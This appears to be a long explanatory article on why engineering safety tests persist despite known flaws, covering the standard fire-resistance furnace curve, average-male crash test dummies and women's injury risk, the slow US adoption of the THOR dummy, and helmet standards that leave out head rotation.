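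A furnace gives the whole specimen roughly the same heat at the same time, but a large open-plan floor doesn't burn all at once. The fire may consume the furniture in one area and then move to the next, so that some beams are heating up while others are already cooling.

A milder fire can be more dangerous than the one in the test furnace. Builders often coat steel with intumescent paint, which swells into an insulating foam when it gets hot. Gales and colleagues cite experiments in which slow heating sometimes did more damage because the paint did not always activate. Running the standard test for longer would not reveal this weakness.

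Laboratories also test parts separately. A floor may do well in a furnace, but in a building it can expand and push against a column, or the connection between them can fail. Law and Bisby list the World Trade Center towers among the cases where such interactions led to collapse. Even a single part may face a different fire from the one in the test. Couchman notes in *What is fire resistance?* that British guidance allows laboratories to heat load-bearing walls from one side, although fire can reach some walls in a building from both sides.

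Two furnaces can also heat the same specimen differently while following the same curve. A thermocouple with a tiny bead responds quickly to hot gas, but a plate thermometer, whose sensor is attached to a metal plate, warms more slowly, so technicians have to burn more fuel to keep its reading on the curve. According to SteelConstruction.info's *Fire testing*, this makes tests controlled by plate thermometers much more severe than tests controlled by small-bead thermocouples.

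European laboratories adopted plate thermometers to make their furnaces more alike, but the American standard kept its thermocouples. These sit inside heavy metal tubes and, like plate thermometers, respond slowly, so European tests are not necessarily much harsher. Still, an hour in one furnace may not be equivalent to an hour in another, so the test has weaknesses in reproducibility as well as in how well it represents real fires.

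### Timber adds its own fuel

When a timber floor burns in a furnace, it supplies some of the heat, so technicians turn down the gas to keep the temperature on the curve. A concrete floor and a timber floor can therefore both earn a two-hour rating even though the laboratory burned much less gas under the timber.

In a real room, the burning timber adds to the heat from the furniture, which can't be reduced to compensate. The fire may become hotter or last longer, and the structure may go on burning after the contents have gone. Exposing both floors to the same temperature is arguably fair, but it doesn't account for these effects. The British committee of 1946 therefore recommended that any structure meant to survive a burnout should be made of incombustible material.

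Testing combustible constructions against the curve has been a problem almost since the curve was introduced. When American laboratories first used it in 1917, their specimens included six timber columns. In most of the tests with exposed wood, temperatures exceeded 927 °C after half an hour, when the curve called for 843 °C. At an ASTM meeting in 1927, Ingberg said that laboratories were testing combustible constructions without any generally accepted view of what the results meant for buildings.

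The question has become more pressing as architects use mass timber (large panels and beams made by joining smaller pieces of wood) in taller buildings. In Fire Engineering's *Unlike Wine, Fire Tests Don’t Get Better with Age*, Glenn Corbett, a former assistant fire chief, doubts that the standard test is appropriate for mass timber. According to Gales and colleagues, engineers currently compensate by covering exposed timber, requiring a longer rating or commissioning special tests. Covering the wood is the most direct solution, as long as the covering stays in place until the fire is out. A longer rating gives a larger safety margin but still relies on a furnace whose gas supply falls as the specimen burns.

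### Is the old test good enough?

Many of the leading fire scientists disliked the test. The Japanese researcher Kunio Kawagoe said his ambition was to abolish it. Law and Bisby consider the criticisms justified but conclude that the test has been good enough for most buildings and most fires.

They give several reasons. Woolson and his colleagues meant the furnace to be harsh, and a part that survives it for a long time usually has qualities that help in a real fire. A century of testing has also taught engineers much about protecting ordinary structures. Regulators have also added safety margins. British guidance requires longer ratings for tall buildings, although a flat on the twentieth floor contains no more fuel than one on the second. The 120-minute rating for buildings above 30 metres came from a compromise with London's building officials, not from an analysis of fire risk, but it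 still makes those buildings more robust.

Couchman, who works for the Steel Construction Institute, makes a similar case based on how rarely structures fail in fire. The low number of failures is reassuring but not conclusive, because severe fires are also rare, and sprinklers and firefighters put out many fires before they can threaten the structure. Corbett points out that the US fire-reporting system does not record how rated walls and floors perform. Without such records, nobody can tell how often the ratings are too low, or how much money builders waste on ratings that are too high.

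Defenders also say that the test is only meant to compare products. In ASTM International's *Standard Test Methods for Fire Tests of Building Construction and Materials* (2023), the ratings "register comparative performance" under specific test conditions. The January 2026 edition also warns that the exposure is "not representative of all fire conditions". The defence is sound when a builder is choosing between two similar gypsum walls. It is weaker for different materials, because Seigel's example shows that a hotter or cooler fire could change which one does better. Building codes also go beyond comparison when they require a fixed number of hours of fire resistance for a particular building.

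The accumulated test results are probably the strongest practical reason to keep the curve. Manufacturers have paid for many furnace tests, and architects choose products from lists of the resulting ratings. If a new curve invalidated those ratings, manufacturers would have to repeat expensive full-scale tests, including many for products with no known problem. Seigel proposed different curves for different types of building, which could multiply the cost.

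### Calculated fires and other alternatives

Engineers can avoid the standard curve more easily in computer calculations than in furnace tests. Eurocode 1, the European standard for loads on structures, includes "parametric" fires, whose temperatures depend on the amount of fuel, the openings that let in air and the materials lining the room. Infoacier's *Steel Buildings in Europe* explains that these fires have a cooling phase and that the method applies to compartments of up to 500 square metres. A parametric fire has one temperature for the whole compartment, so for larger floors engineers have developed "travelling fire" methods, in which the flames move from one area to the next.

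In performance-based design, engineers calculate how a particular building would respond to fire. They estimate the possible fires, how hot each part of the structure would get, and whether the structure would stand. They can include the connections between parts and the effects of cooling after the fire, and they sometimes find that a building needs less protection than the usual rating would require. The results depend on assumptions about fuel and air supply that may no longer hold after a change of tenant. The method also takes time and specialist knowledge, so engineers use it mainly for large, unusual or expensive buildings, such as airports and stadiums. Most ordinary projects still use listed products with standard ratings.

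Researchers have also worked on the tests themselves. *120 years of structural fire testing*, for example, presents the H-TRIS apparatus, which controls the heat transferred to a specimen instead of the temperature of the surrounding gas. Lawson (2009), in *A History of Fire Testing*, called for tests of whole structural systems under realistic fires and loads. The aim was for a building to survive a burnout without even partial collapse. Such tests could reveal failures that do not appear in a furnace test, but they would be far too expensive to repeat for every product.

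The replacement lag is 59 years so far, counting from Seigel's 1967 article. Babrauskas and Williamson wrote in 1978 that some countries, notably Sweden, already had a realistic replacement for the standard fire. If it counts as a better method, lock-in could explain the last 48 of those years. But it was an alternative for design, and many codes now let engineers use calculations instead of ratings. The case for lock-in is weaker for product testing, where a new furnace test would have to rank products more reliably and justify the cost of retesting them.

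New work still uses the old curve. *Prediction of the Most Fire-Sensitive Point in Building Structures with Differentiable Agents* (2025) presents a computer method for finding where a fire would most endanger a building, and its simulated fires follow ISO 834 once they reach a structural part. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025), on a proposed underground particle accelerator, sets out a plan to assess the tunnels with more realistic fires that burn out. For convenience, engineers can then convert the results into minutes on the ISO 834 curve.

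## Does testing with average-male dummies leave women less protected?

Most US crash tests put a dummy modelled on an average-sized man in the driver's seat, and women are more likely than men to suffer certain injuries in similar crashes. Gendered Innovations' *Inclusive Crash Test Dummies*, a Stanford University page, attributes women's worse injuries to the lack of a dummy modelled on an average woman. Crash researchers broadly agree that there is an injury gap, but they disagree about its size and how much of it results from the choice of dummy.

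### From one man to a family of dummies

The first crash dummies came from US Air Force research on ejection seats and parachutes, at a time when few women flew. *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy* (Jermakian, 2022) traces today's dummies to those first ones. Jermakian directs vehicle research at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund and which publishes its own crash ratings.

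After the 1972 *Chrysler* ruling, NHTSA issued its first detailed dummy specification, which was modeled on a midsize man. It allowed the dummy's successor, the Hybrid III, in federal compliance tests from 1986 and later required it. Engineers call the size of these dummies the 50th percentile male because about half of men are larger.

The small female dummy is based on the male one. In 1987 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave Ohio State University a contract to develop Hybrid III dummies in several sizes. An SAE task force chose key lengths and weights from measurements of the smallest 5% of American women. It then scaled each segment of the male dummy to match, keeping the density about the same. The pelvis follows women's anatomy, but Jermakian says the rest is largely based on the midsize male.

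In low-speed crashes, air bags had killed or injured small women who sat close to the steering wheel, which made the need for a small female dummy urgent. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Dummy; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) added this dummy to federal regulations. Laurel Barker, a private citizen, had asked for a dummy about 5 feet 3 inches tall and weighing 125 pounds, to represent an average woman. NHTSA replied that nobody had developed one and that cost limited the number of sizes it could use. It believed the small female and midsize male dummies together represented most women adequately.

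This reply assumes that a car that protects both dummies will also protect people of sizes in between. The average American woman is now 5 feet 4 inches tall and weighs more than 170 pounds, according to Discover's *Why Are There No Crash Test Dummies That Represent Average Women?*. She is taller than the female dummy and shorter than the male one, and weighs about as much as the male one. But she may differ from a man of the same height and weight in the shape of her ribcage or the strength of her bones, and the two dummies do not necessarily represent these differences.

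### Which dummy sits where

NHTSA added a small female dummy to Standard 208's frontal tests in 2003, to Standard 214's side-impact tests in 2010 and to its star ratings with the 2011 model year. Many of these tests still used the midsize male dummy as the driver.

| Test | Driver | Other seats |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 208, frontal | Midsize male or small female, in separate tests | Front passenger of the same size |
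| Standard 214, side barrier | Midsize male | Small female in the rear |
| Standard 214, side pole | Midsize male or small female, in separate tests | None |
| Star rating, frontal | Midsize male | Small female in front |
| Star rating, side barrier | Midsize male | Small female in the rear |
| Star rating, side pole | Small female | None |
| IIHS, frontal | Midsize male | Small female in the rear in one test, midsize male in front in another |
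| IIHS, side | Small female | Small female in the rear |

In a law article, Vogel (2026) objects that the small female dummy is put in the driver's seat only in the side pole test. This is true of the star ratings, but Standard 208 also requires frontal crash tests with a small female dummy in the driver's seat.

European tests also use a mix of midsize male and small female dummies. One United Nations regulation that the EU applies requires midsize male dummies in both front seats for an offset frontal crash, and another requires a male dummy in the driver's seat and a small female dummy beside it for a full-width crash. In 2015 Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, introduced a full-width test with a small female dummy in the driver's seat. None of these tests uses a dummy the size of an average woman.

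### Women's injuries in US crashes

The broadest recent evidence comes from Craig, Atwood and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes*. These NHTSA researchers combined two national surveys of police-reported crashes, covering 2000 to 2022 except for 2016. They studied 25 injury outcomes in each of six types of crash, using 150 statistical models in total. The injury severity scale runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). Level 2, "moderate", includes many broken bones and concussions, and level 3, "serious", includes injuries such as a collapsed lung.

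Each model is a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the odds of an injury:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × female + β₂X₂ + β₃X₃ + …

Here p is the probability of injury, "female" is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the X terms are the other factors. The odds ratio for women is e raised to the power β₁, and a ratio of 1 means no difference between the sexes.

An odds ratio of 1.46 means that women's odds of injury are 46% higher than men's, but the increase in risk is somewhat smaller. If 6 of every 100 men are injured, their odds are 6/94, or 0.064. Multiplying by 1.46 gives women odds of 0.093, or about 8.5 injured in every 100, which is 42% more risk. The two percentages are closer for rarer injuries.

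| Outcome in frontal crashes | Odds ratio, women to men | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse injury | 1.46 | 1.18–1.81 |
| Moderate or worse foot or ankle injury | 2.28 | 1.23–4.21 |
| Serious or worse injury | 1.16 | 0.94–1.45 |
| Serious or worse head injury | 0.81 | 0.53–1.25 |
| Death | 0.82 | 0.64–1.05 |

The last three intervals include 1, so these results are compatible with no difference. Women had significantly higher odds in 39 of the 150 models (26%), and men in none. If sex made no difference, chance would produce about four significant results in each direction. The models overlap, so the 39 results are not independent. Most differences in serious injury were not significant. Of the 60 models for serious injuries to particular parts of the body, women had significantly higher odds in 14, and half of those were for rollovers, which involved only about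 4% of the occupants.

The models control for the change in speed during the crash, seat belt use, seating position, age, body mass index, the type of vehicle and, in collisions between two vehicles, their relative weight. They also control for height, so if short women fare worse because designers tuned a car for a taller dummy, part of that harm may be counted as an effect of height instead of sex. That part may be small, since height had no significant association with 86% of the injuries studied.

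Missing data are a bigger weakness. About 68% of occupants lacked at least one relevant measurement, and the researchers filled the gaps with values from similar cases. For all non-rollover crashes combined, the odds ratio for moderate or worse injury was 1.39 with these values and 1.85 without them. An earlier version of the study, from 2023, wrongly left out people with no injury to the body part being analysed. Correcting this moved the estimates towards higher odds for women.

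### Vehicle choice and the larger estimates

Public debate often relies on a larger number. Fortune (2025) tells of a crash survivor who became a campaigner after reading that women are 73% more likely to be injured in a frontal crash. The figure comes from University of Virginia researchers, who found 73% greater odds of serious injury for belted women than for belted men. They controlled for crash severity, the occupant's age, height and body mass index, and the car's model year. This list doesn't include vehicle size or type.

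Men and women tend to crash in different vehicles. IIHS's *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021) reports that more than 20% of men crashed in pickups, compared with less than 5% of women. In front-to-side and front-to-rear collisions, men were also more likely to be driving the striking vehicle, whose driver is usually safer.

That report is based on *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males* (Brumbelow and Jermakian, 2021). Before allowing for such differences, Brumbelow and Jermakian found that women in frontal crashes were about three times as likely as men to have a moderate injury and twice as likely to have a serious one. They then kept only crashes in which the front air bag deployed and a mismatch between vehicles would have mattered little. In those crashes, the odds ratio for women compared with men was still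 2.23 for moderate or worse injury, but it was 0.98 for serious injuries outside the arms and legs. The second estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.7.

Other studies find a smaller gap for serious injuries. In crashes from 2017 to 2021, Dalmotas, Chouinard and colleagues (2023) found that women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were 33.9% higher than men's, but their odds of a serious or worse injury were only 4.5% higher. *Comparison of male and female SUV-driver injury rates in similar crashes* reports that among belted SUV drivers in head-on collisions in 13 states, women were 17% more likely than men to be seriously hurt or killed. When the other vehicle was also an SUV, the difference was 11% and no longer statistically significant.

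Vehicle choice therefore explains much of the gap in serious injuries, but women's additional leg and foot injuries remain after researchers match the crashes.

### The shrinking gap in deaths

Estimating the risk of death requires a different method, because a national database of fatal crashes leaves out crashes that everyone survived. *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts* (Noh, Atwood and colleagues, 2022) compares drivers with the passengers beside them. Both are in the same car and the same crash, so the comparison largely removes the effects of the car's size and the force of the impact. Suppose that 115 female drivers die for every 100 male passengers killed beside them, while male drivers and their male passengers die in equal numbers. A female driver's risk of death is then 1.15 times a male driver's, or 15% higher.

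In vehicles from model years 1960 to 2009, women's risk of death was 18.3% higher than men's (±1.2 percentage points). The gap was 6.3% in model years 2010 to 2020 and 2.9% in 2015 to 2020. The last figure is uncertain by 9.8 points either way, so the true gap could be zero or more than 12%. But in cars struck on the occupant's own side, women's risk remained at least 20% higher than men's with every generation of belts and air bags.

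Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, report a larger gap for young adults. In crashes from 2010 to 2020, women aged 25 in passenger cars were about 12% more likely to die than men of the same age. The sample includes older cars, so the result doesn't contradict the trend in new models. Abrams and Bass argue that known differences between the sexes do not explain the gap.

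The gap between women's and men's risk of death in a crash narrowed while most tests still used a midsize male dummy in the driver's seat, which suggests that tests with a male dummy can also improve protection for women. For belted occupants without air bags, women's risk of death was 21.0% higher than men's. The difference was 5.8% in vehicles with air bags and newer belts that tighten at the start of a crash and then give slightly to limit the force on the chest.

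But the test dummies changed during the same period. NHTSA had introduced the small female dummy partly to make air bags safer for small women, and the newest cars had to pass tests with it in both front seats. We can't tell from the trend how much of it came from this change and how much from better belts and air bags. The gap in injuries also did not clearly follow the gap in deaths. When Craig and colleagues compared vehicles from before and after model year 2009, women's odds of injury relative to men's were lower in the newer group in 21 of 36 models, but only one reduction was statistically significant.

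IIHS ratings offer a more direct comparison. Cars that did well in its moderate overlap frontal test, which puts a male dummy at the wheel, reduced most injuries at least as much for women as for men. Cars that did well in its side test, which has used small female dummies since 2003, also helped women at least as much as men. The frontal test did not favour men, as it should have if the sex of the dummy largely determined who benefited. But women can still be worse off after equal improvements if they started with a higher risk.

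### How much could a different dummy change?

A dummy affects injuries only through the designs that engineers choose to pass the test, so it is misleading to divide the injury gap between women and men into separate shares for dummies, seating and anatomy. Suppose women's ankles break under less force than men's. Anatomy is the immediate cause, but the test may also be partly responsible, because a lower force limit based on women's ankles might have led manufacturers to build softer footwells.

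Researchers have only begun to sort out these causes. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) describes a review of deaths among belted front-seat occupants, in which personal factors such as age, height, belt use and seating position influenced the outcome for 32% of the women and 18% of the men. The agency is also studying women's ribs and whether an ankle is more vulnerable with the foot on the brake or the accelerator.

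Jermakian doubts that moving the small Hybrid III into the driver's seat would help much with leg injuries, because the small dummy probably wouldn't reveal anything about the lower leg that the male version misses. IIHS still held this view in November 2025, when the US government announced the design of THOR-05F, the small female version of the THOR dummy. An IIHS spokesperson told Carrier Management (2025) that its researchers were content with the existing dummies.

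Neck injuries give more support to the case for a different dummy. *Sex-related disparities in vehicle crash injury and hemodynamics* cites research in which measures to prevent neck injuries did not work equally well for men and women. Developers outside NHTSA have built a prototype dummy of an average-sized woman for rear-impact tests. It could help show whether seats designed for a woman of that size protect women better.

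NHTSA said the January 2026 injury study affirmed the need for the new female dummy when it announced the study. The study shows that women need better protection from some injuries, but it did not investigate causes. Measuring the dummy's effect would require comparing cars designed using the dummy with cars designed without it. Nobody can do that for an average-sized female dummy while no required test uses one.

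The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the Stanford page makes. Male dummies are unlikely to account for most of the difference in serious injuries, but they may have allowed some leg, foot and neck injuries to persist. HSToday reported that GAO found NHTSA had known of women's greater risks for at least two decades without completing its response. This delay is not yet lock-in in the strict sense, because there is no proven dummy of an average-sized woman to replace the male one. NHTSA is still collecting data to help decide whether it needs one.

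## Why has US adoption of the THOR crash dummy taken so long?

The Hybrid III has been part of federal regulations since 1986, and NHTSA has spent much of the time since then developing a more lifelike successor, THOR (Test device for Human Occupant Restraint). THOR comes in a midsize male version and a small female one, which represents a woman who is about 151 cm tall and weighs 49 kg. Euro NCAP has used the male version to rate cars since 2020, but US safety standards and federal ratings don't yet use either version.

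### What THOR measures

Standard 208 sets seven limits for the midsize male Hybrid III: one for the head, three for the neck, two for the chest and one for the thigh bones. It has none for the abdomen, the pelvis or the lower legs. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; THOR 50th Percentile Adult Male Test Dummy* (2023), the agency's proposal to add the male THOR to its regulations, describes how the new dummy differs:

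- **Head and neck:** The face has an insert that deforms on impact. Separate parts of the neck represent the muscles and the bones with their ligaments, so the head moves more naturally and the readings predict neck injuries better.
- **Chest:** Sensors track the ribs at four points in three dimensions. The Hybrid III measures only how far the breastbone moves inward, although a seat belt crosses the chest diagonally and can press harder on one side.
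- **Spine:** Flexible joints let the dummy bend during a crash, and technicians can adjust its posture beforehand. This could help with the unusual seats that designers may put in self-driving cars.
- **Abdomen:** Sensors at two points measure how far the belly is pushed in, for example by a lap belt that has slid off the hips.
- **Pelvis and legs:** A sensor in the hip socket measures the force coming up the thigh. The thigh and shin have parts that compress, and the ankle has a stand-in for the Achilles tendon.

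More detailed readings can also help engineers choose between designs. In a 2014 sled study that NHTSA cites, THOR was more sensitive than the Hybrid III to changes in seat belts and air bags. In another, engineers used THOR to test a three-chamber air bag, which reduced the predicted risk of brain injury from head rotation.

### Scoring a dummy against donated bodies

To measure biofidelity, researchers subject donated human bodies and a dummy to the same impact. In one test of the female THOR, a 14 kg probe hits the upper chest at 4.3 metres per second. The bodies' responses give an average curve and a standard deviation at each moment. In its basic form, NHTSA's score compares the dummy's distance from that average with the spread among the bodies:

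score = √( Σ(dummy − average body)² ÷ Σ(standard deviation of bodies)² )

Suppose the bodies push back with an average force of 2,000 newtons (standard deviation 250), and the dummy pushes back with 2,400. The dummy's force is 400 newtons from the average, so its score is 400 ÷ 250, or 1.6. Lower scores are better, and NHTSA's target is below 2.

*NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for the female THOR and the small female Hybrid III. The verbal ratings come from an NHTSA handout, *THOR 5th Percentile Female*.

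| Body region | Female THOR | Small female Hybrid III |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 1.05 (excellent) | 1.77 (good) |
| Neck | 1.11 (excellent) | 2.08 (poor) |
| Shoulder | 0.71 (excellent) | 2.14 (poor) |
| Chest | 1.50 (good) | 4.25 (poor) |
| Abdomen | 1.69 (good) | 3.36 (poor) |
| Legs and feet | 1.22 (good) | 2.35 (poor) |
| Average | 1.21 | 2.66 |

The ratings obscure large differences between parts of the old dummy. Its neck only just misses the target, but its chest is more than four standard deviations from the average body.

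The scores also depend on small samples. The upper-chest comparison used six small female bodies. For the lower chest, NHTSA scaled results from seven tests on midsize male bodies, so part of the evidence for the female dummy comes from men. A dummy can also get a good score more easily when the bodies in a sample differ widely. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the scores of 4.25 and 1.50, but they matter more for the head, where the old dummy also did well. In January 2026, NHTSA was still comparing the whole dummy with whole bodies in sled tests.

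### Two decades of work on the male version

NHTSA introduced the first THOR design in 2001. A 2005 version had different dimensions and was more durable, and a modification kit followed in 2011. Engineers then added a shoulder from a European research project and converted the drawings to metric units. NHTSA published drawings in 2015 and revised them in 2016, 2020 and 2023. A laboratory that bought an early THOR therefore did not have the dummy that NHTSA eventually proposed.

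Adoption has also been slow in Europe, where officials wanted to use THOR in regulation as well as in ratings. A 2017 study for them recommended that THOR replace the male Hybrid III in the United Nations regulation on full-width frontal crashes. A 2018 study estimated that switching to THOR with stricter limits would initially cost 16 euros per car and make cars 6% more effective at preventing serious injuries. The European Commission planned for a UN vote by the end of 2021, but regulators were still considering the change in September 2023.

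That month NHTSA proposed adding the male THOR to Part 572, its collection of dummy specifications. It had tentatively concluded that the dummy was lifelike and durable enough for compliance tests and gave sufficiently repeatable results. In July 2024 NHTSA issued a supplement, *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; THOR 50th Percentile Adult Male Test Dummy* (2024), which said the agency had since completed four more research reports and invited comments for another month. In January 2026 NHTSA reported to Congress that it was still considering the comments to decide what to do next.

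### The female version's broken ribs

Between 2015 and 2018 NHTSA and Humanetics, the leading manufacturer of crash dummies, built three prototypes of the female THOR. These did well in the front seats of cars in six crashes, three at 30 km/h and three at 56 km/h. But when engineers put the dummy in a rear seat on a sled and simulated a 56 km/h crash, its ribs bent permanently, sensors broke and data were lost.

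The sled test was severe because the seat belt lacked the tightening and force-limiting features of newer belts. A small dummy's chest is also hard to design because softer ribs may respond more like a person's but break more easily.

Between 2022 and 2024, engineers changed the material and shape of the ribs and moved the sensor mounts. NHTSA slides show that this took several attempts. In one version, the ribs kept their shape, but the seventh rib hit the spine about 70 milliseconds into the test and a sensor reached the end of its travel. The current version finished the sled test without major damage or lost data, and the distances engineers measured between points on the ribs before and after the test all changed by less than 3 mm. The chest's biofidelity score worsened only slightly, from 1.4 to 1.5, so the stronger chest is still far more lifelike than the Hybrid III's.

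NHTSA could perhaps have approved the 2018 design for front seats only, where it had survived testing. But it also wanted to use the dummy in rear seats, and a dummy that loses data in severe crashes is less useful for assessing the crashes most likely to cause injury.

In November 2025 NHTSA released the dummy's drawings, assembly manual and test results. Manufacturers could then build the dummy and carmakers could try it, but the release did not add it to any federal test. According to Michigan Public's *The female crash test dummy has been a long time coming* (2025), NHTSA will start the process of adding it to the star ratings in 2027–2028. Humanetics' *The Turning Point for Inclusive Automotive Safety* instead gives those years as the target for completing the rules.

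### Missing injury limits

Each new dummy needs its own injury limits. If the female THOR's chest compresses by 40 mm, engineers need to know how often that reading corresponds to broken ribs in a woman of that size. They find out by exposing donated female bodies and the dummy to the same forces, then relating the dummy's readings to the injuries in the bodies.

In January 2026 NHTSA was still developing these injury criteria for the neck, chest, abdomen, pelvis, hip, shin and ankle. It had collected the hip data and was analysing them, but was still collecting data for the shin and ankle. The agency also planned to crash the same car models with the female THOR and the small Hybrid III to check that the new limits were reasonable. It had not finished the instructions for seating the dummy.

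A lack of injury limits explains much less of the delay to the male THOR, because NHTSA published injury criteria for its head, neck, chest, abdomen, pelvis and legs in 2020.

### Procedure and politics

NHTSA (2024) sets out nine stages between the idea for a dummy and its use in crash tests, and the agency was taking six advanced dummies through this process at once. It wrote the plan after GAO criticised it in 2023 for missing milestones. The plan itself was late, as were several other steps:

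| Step | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| UN vote on the male THOR | End of 2021 | Still under consideration in September 2023 |
| Research for a rule on the female THOR | 2023 | Injury criteria unfinished in January 2026 |
| NHTSA's plan for advanced dummies | December 2023 | Published in March 2024 |
| US final rule on the male THOR | November 2024 | Comments still under review in January 2026 |

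The November 2024 date came from the federal regulatory agenda, as reported in Humanetics' *The U.S. Spring 2024 Regulatory Agenda Confirms THOR-50M Final Rule* (2024).

Humanetics's patent on part of the male THOR's shoulder added more work. The company could have changed the part so that it no longer fitted older dummies, or so that newer dummies responded differently. NHTSA therefore designed, built and tested an alternative shoulder joint. It also negotiated an understanding with Humanetics about the company's designs, which it published in July 2024.

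The proposal to add the male THOR to Part 572 would not require anyone to use the dummy. NHTSA would have to amend Standard 208 separately before carmakers could certify cars with it, and make another separate change to use it in the star ratings. The agency said in 2023 that it would propose the change to Standard 208 in the near future. Its 2026 report mentions only the proposal for Part 572.

Some members of Congress have tried to force a decision. The U.S. Senate's *She DRIVES Act* (2025) would give the Department of Transportation 15 days to add both versions of THOR to the regulations. The bill reached the Senate calendar in July 2025 but had not become law by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 161* (2026). It could end the wait for the male dummy, but the female one would still need valid injury limits.

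Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed "years of delays" when the U.S. Department of Transportation released the female dummy's design. But his department promised only to consider using it in the star ratings once a final rule was in place. In June, Humanetics (2026) still described regulators in the United States, the European Union and China as moving toward adoption. A September podcast episode, *America needs fat dummies* (2026), described federal tests as still relying on the old male dummy.

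### Objections from carmakers and insurers

Each new dummy can cost more than $1 million, according to Michigan Public. A laboratory can reuse a dummy in many crashes, so the cost per car model is much lower. But a large test programme needs several dummies, spare parts and trained technicians.

Some American carmakers also argue that the female THOR may exaggerate injury risks and make seat belts and air bags look less useful than they are (McMurray and McAvoy, 2025, *Car-crash injury risks are higher for women*). A dummy that gives higher readings than the old one doesn't necessarily exaggerate risk, because its limits can be set higher too. But if NHTSA set the limits wrongly, carmakers might redesign restraints to prevent injuries that rarely happen, possibly reducing protection against common ones. Nobody can properly assess this objection until the injury criteria are ready.

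Repeatability is a weaker objection now than it was in 2018. NHTSA ran 570 tests with three female dummies in four laboratories, and the standard deviation of every measurement was within the required 10% of the average. NHTSA will accept any dummy that reads within 10% of the average, the same margin it uses for the male THOR. In the lower-chest test, the average compression was 42.7 mm, so an acceptable dummy can read anywhere from 38.4 to 46.9 mm. Because two acceptable dummies could differ by 8.5 mm in the same test, a carmaker would need to design its cars to stay well below the limit.

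A single dominant supplier can charge high prices and become a bottleneck if many laboratories order dummies at once. Consumer Reports notes that the published drawings let other manufacturers build the female THOR, which should help. A rival would still need enough orders to justify the investment, and laboratories have little reason to order a dummy that no federal test uses.

In 2022, Jermakian explained why IIHS prefers to keep its existing dummies. She acknowledged that the Hybrid III is based on old and limited data from volunteers, cadavers and animals. But over decades of crash tests, researchers have become very good at interpreting its readings by comparing them with injuries in real crashes. They can't yet interpret a newer dummy's readings as well, and any dummy represents only one body. She preferred to add computer simulations, which can represent people of many shapes and sizes.

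No regulation requires the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) to use the Hybrid III, so legal obstacles can't explain its choice of dummy. The choice is a clear case of increasing returns, in which a tool becomes more useful the more it is used. The accumulated data are a good reason to keep the old dummy for injuries that it measures well. They are a weaker reason for abdominal injuries, because the abdomen of the small Hybrid III responds much less like a person's. Simulations don't remove the need for better dummies, because engineers have to check the models against physical tests.

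### An option beside the old dummy

NHTSA planned to let carmakers choose between the male THOR and the male Hybrid III when certifying cars under Standard 208. This would make the switch much cheaper, because existing designs could keep their approvals and companies that already use THOR for European ratings could use the same dummy for research and American certification. NHTSA expected carmakers to choose THOR for this reason.

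The drawback is that carmakers could choose whichever dummy makes the test easier to pass. Suppose a car reaches 90% of the chest limit with the Hybrid III but 110% with THOR. Its maker could certify it with the Hybrid III and leave the seat belts unchanged. A car with the opposite results could pass with THOR. No car would have to improve, and some that fail today's test could become legal unless NHTSA set the limits so that THOR was at least as strict in every respect.

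Making a new dummy optional can be a useful first stage. The Hybrid III was optional at first, which gave laboratories time to buy it and learn to use it. In 2023, NHTSA announced only the optional stage for THOR. Without a date for retiring the Hybrid III, a carmaker that sells only in the United States would have little reason to switch.

### How much of the delay is lock-in?

For the male THOR, a better method was arguably available by 2020, when NHTSA had published its injury criteria and Euro NCAP was using it to rate cars. By a stricter standard, it was available in July 2024, when NHTSA had finished the remaining research and reached its understanding with Humanetics. Lock-in can therefore explain roughly two to six of the 25 years since the first design. Most of the earlier delay came from developing the dummy. The recent delay is harder to defend, because the pending rule would only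 specify the dummy, without requiring anyone to buy one.

The delay in adopting the female THOR is not yet lock-in in the strict sense, because the dummy's chest was too fragile until the redesign and it still lacks the injury limits that a pass/fail test needs. The delay will become lock-in if NHTSA completes those limits and the Hybrid III remains the only small female dummy in Standard 208 for years afterwards.

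The female THOR was late partly because NHTSA developed the male version first, as engineers had done with the Hybrid III. The agency introduced the first male THOR in 2001 and didn't begin building female prototypes with Humanetics until 2015.

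## Why do many helmet standards leave out head rotation?

Most helmet standards require laboratories to drop a helmeted headform, a model of the wearer's head, straight down and measure how abruptly it stops. In real falls the head usually hits the ground at an angle and starts to turn, and this rotation can injure the brain even if the skull stays intact. The US and European standards for bicycle helmets still don't test for rotation, although a United Nations regulation for motorcycle helmets now does.

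### The straight drop

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates bicycle helmets in the United States. Its *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance* explains that a laboratory first keeps some helmets in the heat, some in the cold and some under water. Technicians then strap each helmet to a headform containing an accelerometer and drop it along a rail or wires onto a steel anvil. The helmet hits a flat anvil at 6.2 metres per second, after a drop of about 2 metres, and a rounded or curb-shaped anvil at 4.8 metres per second. A helmet fails if any reading exceeds 300 g, or 300 times the acceleration due to gravity.

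The accelerometer records the headform's linear acceleration, which is how quickly its speed changes, but not its rotation. The US motorcycle helmet rule also leaves out rotation. According to Lloyd (2017), a biomechanics consultant, the test apparatus fixes the headform rigidly to the falling carriage, so the headform can't rotate.

### How rotation injures the brain

In 1943 the Oxford physicist A. H. S. Holbourn argued that rotation was the main cause of brain injury. Brain tissue is about as hard to compress as water, but it changes shape as easily as soft jelly. A blow that moves the head in a straight line raises the pressure inside the skull without distorting the brain much. When the skull suddenly turns, the brain lags behind and shears, which stretches nerve fibres and the veins that connect the brain to its outer covering.

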